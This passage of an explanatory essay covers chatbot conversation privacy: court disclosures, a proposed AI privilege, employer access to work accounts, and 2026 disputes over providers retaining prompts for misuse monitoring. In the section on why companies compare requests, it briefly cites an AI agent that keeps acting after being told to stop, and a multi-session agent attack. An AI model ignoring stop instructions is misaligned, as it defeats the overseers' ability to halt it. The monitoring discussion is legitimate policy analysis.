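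These counts cover only government requests, so they leave out the largest disclosures, which were made in private lawsuits. The publishers' case alone involved more than 100 million conversations, although without names. A government request usually concerns a particular suspect, and investigators often want the name. In a case *Forbes* reported in October 2025, a suspect had described some ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and US investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the person who had typed them. The prompts were harmless, which shows that a chat can help identify someone even when its subject is unrelated to the investigation.

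### The proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege". He argued that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge’s order*, 2025). Such a privilege would let users keep their conversations out of court in at least some cases.

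The main argument for a chatbot privilege is the same as for existing privileges. Doctors and lawyers can't help clients who hide important facts, and people now take many of the same problems to chatbots, some because they can't afford a professional. Without a chatbot privilege, the law protects what someone tells a therapist they can pay for, but not what someone else tells ChatGPT about the same distress.

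Opponents reply that privileges protect particular relationships rather than particular subjects. Rakoff wrote that they depend on a "trusting human relationship" with a professional who has duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. His opinion cites the law professor Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*. A privilege also hides evidence from people who may need it. If a privilege covered every chat, a fraudster could plan a scheme with a chatbot and keep the plan from the victims.

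A broad privilege would also have helped OpenAI by giving it a stronger argument against handing over the 20 million conversations, some of which may show that it infringed copyright. This doesn't make Altman's argument wrong, but it matters who could invoke the privilege. If it belonged to users, as attorney-client privilege belongs to clients, a company would be less able to use it to protect itself.

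A privilege also covers only legal proceedings, so it would not stop a provider from training on a conversation, letting staff read it or using it to select ads. Doctors must also keep patients' secrets outside court, an obligation that Altman's comparison leaves out. Lawmakers could limit the privilege to conversations about health, legal problems or emotional distress, and grant it only if the provider accepted a duty of confidentiality that ruled out those uses. Courts would still have to decide how to treat conversations that mix these subjects with others.

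Providers can protect some chats without a new law. In its November 2025 post about the Times, OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would make conversations inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI". Such encryption could have kept the woman's letter out of a sample like the publishers', if OpenAI had made no readable copy for research. Encryption would not have helped Heppner, because the FBI found the documents at Heppner's home.

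## Workplace accounts and retention for misuse monitoring

An opponent in a lawsuit usually needs a court's help to get a person's chats, but an employer may already have them if the person used a work account. Suppose Calderbrook Freight gives its staff accounts on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. The woman with multiple sclerosis uses hers to ask how to manage fatigue on early shifts, whether the firm has underpaid her overtime, and how to word a job application to a rival. Her manager would be interested in all three questions, and the firm controls the account that contains them.

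### What an employer can see and keep

According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), *The Washington Post* found that administrators of OpenAI and Anthropic work accounts may be able to see employees' chats and files, depending on the service.

Anthropic offers organisations a Compliance API that lets an employer's software retrieve records of how staff use Claude. The table shows how long these records last, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* as of December 2026.

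| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Activity Feed | 6 years |
| Chats, files and projects in Claude's chat service | The period the employer has set, unless the employee deletes them sooner |
| Transcripts of sessions on an employee's computer, in Claude Code or Cowork | 6 years, or the employer's own period if it has set a limit |
| Transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud | No default period |

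The woman can therefore delete her question about the rival firm, but this would not affect a copy her employer had already exported. She may have less control if she uses Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for longer office tasks. If she asked it to compare her payslips with her rota, the transcript could last for six years. Anthropic says employees can delete chats early but does not say whether they can do the same with these transcripts.

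These documents describe what employers can do, but not how often they do it. Calderbrook Freight might not look at anyone's chats in an ordinary year. But if she made a formal complaint about her overtime, the firm would have a reason to search for her questions to Claude about it.

### Personal accounts on work computers

If she used a personal account instead, the firm's administrators could not retrieve her chats through Anthropic. They might still be able to read them if she used a company laptop, since some employers install software that records screens or the websites staff visit. A provider's privacy policy does not restrict that software.

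*The Post* also identified a dozen recent legal proceedings in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records. Tech Times UK reports that in many of them, investigators or lawyers got the transcripts from the user's device rather than the AI company. These were not necessarily employment cases, but they show that the device can be the easiest place to get a chat. Using her own phone and mobile connection would protect an employee better than using a personal account at her desk.

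A personal account is usually worse than a workplace account for customers' records. If an employee pasted a customer's complaint into a personal account, Anthropic's consumer terms would apply instead of her employer's contract with Anthropic. Anthropic could then train on the complaint if she had left on the setting that allows training.

### What employees are told

OpenAI warns employees directly about administrators' access. Anthropic describes the Compliance API in technical documentation for developers and administrators, where few employees would look.

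Anthropic describes itself in that documentation as a data processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles data on another's behalf. In Europe, the employer then has the main duty to tell staff what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Whether the woman knows her employer can read her chats therefore depends largely on Calderbrook Freight, which might mention it only in a computer-use policy she signed on her first day. She would see a line beside the chat box, such as "Your administrator can read this conversation", when she needed it.

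### What zero data retention leaves out

Even if her employer has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, her chats may still be kept. The standard agreement mainly covers the API and does not cover the chat services in Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans. It also restricts only Anthropic, so if Calderbrook Freight built an HR assistant on the API, the firm could save every question in its own database.

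The agreement has exceptions even for the API. Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks even when nothing is flagged. The agreement also does not cover features that need storage to work. For example, Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It does not necessarily block these features for customers with an agreement, so a developer could upload a payroll file without noticing that Anthropic would store it.

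OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval to have their content left out. Even for customers with this approval, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

Despite these gaps, organisations have good reason to want such an agreement, because a provider cannot leak or hand over text it never stored. For example, the 2025 order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations did not apply to API customers who had one.

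### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, initially Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company would keep prompts to these models and their answers for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. An organisation with an existing zero-retention agreement could keep that agreement for older models, but to use the new ones it had to switch on storage for at least one *workspace*, a separate area within its account.

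Anthropic held the text if the customer bought access directly, but it stayed in Amazon's or Google's systems if the customer used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform. In June, Anthropic wrote that its employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented copying and downloading, and a log that they could not alter would record each access.

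By October, the wording of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* had become looser. The article gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when human review can occur, and no longer mentions the block on copying. It still describes the log and the small group of reviewers. Anthropic may not have changed its practice, but it promises customers less in the later version.

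Both versions state that consumer plans were unaffected. The June article explained that Anthropic already retained consumers' messages and answers "for safety purposes", and the October version left out the purpose. The rule therefore removed a protection that Free, Pro and Max users had never had. Anthropic can also keep an undeleted consumer chat for far longer than the 30 days that organisations objected to.

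### Why the companies want to compare requests

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some misuse becomes visible only when a system compares many requests. An automated check that examines each request as it arrives and then discards it would miss this kind of misuse. If a criminal used an employee's stolen login for two weeks, for example, each request might look like normal office work even though the series as a whole was unusual for that employee. Anthropic says stolen logins are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

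AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A single request might not show this, because the instruction to stop came earlier. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent worked across several sessions.

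The argument is sound, since a company cannot compare a new request with one it has deleted, but it is less clear how much text the company must keep. Anthropic already kept the results of its safety checks under the old agreements, and its help article does not explain why comparing those results would not be enough. One likely reason is that the results cover only what the system checked for at the time, whereas investigators can recheck stored text when they discover a new kind of attack. Neither company says in its announcement how many attacks it has caught only because it had stored the text, so outsiders cannot judge how much the storage improves safety.

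Anthropic expected the rule to cost it business. In an August risk report, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular, especially if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it was willing to lose business over it, but that does not show that the rule works.

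### The objection from banks, hospitals and law firms

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous consultant who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. Some of the anger was about training. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, warned in July that companies paid for AI twice, once with money and again with the knowledge they had to reveal. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data without permission, so the fear of training is a weak objection to a rule about storage unless a customer distrusts those promises.

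Firms that hold other people's records had a stronger objection. Suppose the woman's neurologist used software built on Claude Fable 5 to summarise her scans. Under the June rule, a company she had never dealt with could keep the summary for a month, and one of its reviewers could read it if a safety system flagged it by mistake. The clinic might have promised its patients that this would not happen.

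The GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis and suitable safeguards. HIPAA doesn't require immediate deletion, and Anthropic's arrangement for patient data under HIPAA lets it retain some of the data with extra protection. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes too far in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because data retention would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules.

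The practical difficulties are more convincing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that when a company adds another business that stores its data, it has to notify its own customers and change contracts. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They accepted that a person should check the system's warnings but wanted one of their own staff to do it. Law firms had another reason to worry after *Heppner*, because the judge had relied partly on Anthropic's right to keep and disclose chats.

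### Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's revision

On 19 August OpenAI announced a different solution, Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the prompts and answers on its own systems, and OpenAI's automated software either compares them there or retrieves them first. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff do not see the text. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate. If it wants to appeal, it can show OpenAI the conversation.

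Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, and a public beta began in November. Customers can keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic and sends warnings to the customer. Pogorelec reports that the warnings contain no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the stored conversations. The conversations are also not used for training.

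The table compares the arrangements as the companies described them by November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Which people at the provider may read it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers of their platforms | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag | After 30 days, unless flagged or the law requires longer |
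| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | None | The customer decides |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | None, except for images flagged as possible child abuse | The customer controls the storage |
| OpenAI's "Private Retention" | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | None, unless the law requires it; the same exception for images | No separate period given |
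| OpenAI's "Safety Retention" | OpenAI, for flagged content | Reviewers | No separate period given |

The last two rows qualify OpenAI's promise that zero data retention would continue. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, after warning them in writing. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but in those cases its staff may read content its systems flag. In the August announcement, OpenAI stated that staff would not get access to customers' content even when the system flagged it.

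Anthropic's documents also leave it unclear whether the company can keep flagged text under the new system. Anthropic told customers that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. Yet its December documentation still allows it to keep flagged text for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place", and does not exempt the new system. A hospital's lawyers would want Anthropic to settle this in the contract.

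By the autumn, the two companies mostly agreed. Both wanted the text stored for a while, and both had accepted that the customer could store it. The Stack points out that Anthropic's revised system still requires storage that its software can monitor. This fits the safety argument, which justifies keeping requests long enough to compare them but does not justify having the provider hold them or its staff read them.

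Anthropic's temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with its argument. Less than a month after calling storage essential, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without storage until the new system was ready. Stolen logins were among Anthropic's reasons for the rule, and criminals can steal a bank employee's login even if, as Anthropic may have judged, the bank itself is unlikely to attack anyone. Either Anthropic thought the danger tolerable for a few months, or it needed to keep these customers during that time.

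Customer-held storage also has weaknesses. If an organisation's managers are themselves misusing the model, a warning sent only to the organisation reaches the wrong people. OpenAI addresses this by receiving a signal about the type and severity of the activity, which allows it to suspend the customer. Anthropic's announcement does not describe an equivalent signal. Automated systems also make mistakes, and the provider cannot read the conversation to correct them. In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such designs, some of which rely on confidential computing.

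### What organisations could negotiate

Anthropic changed its rule within 12 weeks. By its own account, it worked with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo's head of information security said the result was "exactly what we asked for", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, individuals could opt out of having their data used for training, but could not choose to use their own encryption keys or store their data outside Anthropic.

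Eligible organisations can also get a record of when Anthropic's staff open their data. Christakis recommended something similar for ordinary users, whose chats Anthropic's reviewers may read without telling them. OpenAI promises business customers advance written notice before it withdraws zero data retention, and it lets them appeal against a safety decision while choosing how much to reveal. None of this applies to people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, whose data settings did not change, according to Axios.

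Some of the difference between workplace and consumer accounts is justified. A provider can verify an organisation's identity and hold it to a contract, while anyone with an email address can open a consumer account. Most individuals also want a history they can return to, and few could run their own cloud storage. But these reasons do not explain why consumers cannot see a log of staff access, which would need no storage on their side. They also do not rule out keeping the encryption key on the user's phone, which OpenAI could do with the encryption it said in 2025 it was developing.

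Small organisations may be no better placed than individuals. A clinic with three doctors handles the same kinds of confidential information as a large hospital but has much less bargaining power. Anthropic checks each applicant's eligibility for the new system and warns on its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that applying does not guarantee access. Customers who store the text themselves must also pay their cloud company for the storage.

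The people whose details are in the text had no direct part in these negotiations either. A patient benefits if a hospital keeps its records away from Anthropic, because their interests largely coincide, but an employee's interests may conflict with her employer's. If Calderbrook Freight used the new system for an HR assistant, the woman's questions would be kept in the firm's own storage, under the firm's keys, and the firm would decide who could read them. That control could leave her with less privacy than if Anthropic stored the questions for a month, because nobody who knew her would be likely to see them there.

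People who don't want a provider to hold their conversations can run an open model, which anyone may download, on their own computer. Forlini notes that a mini PC can run some small models but not the most advanced ones. A small model might be good enough for a letter about medical leave, provided the computer does not belong to the employer.
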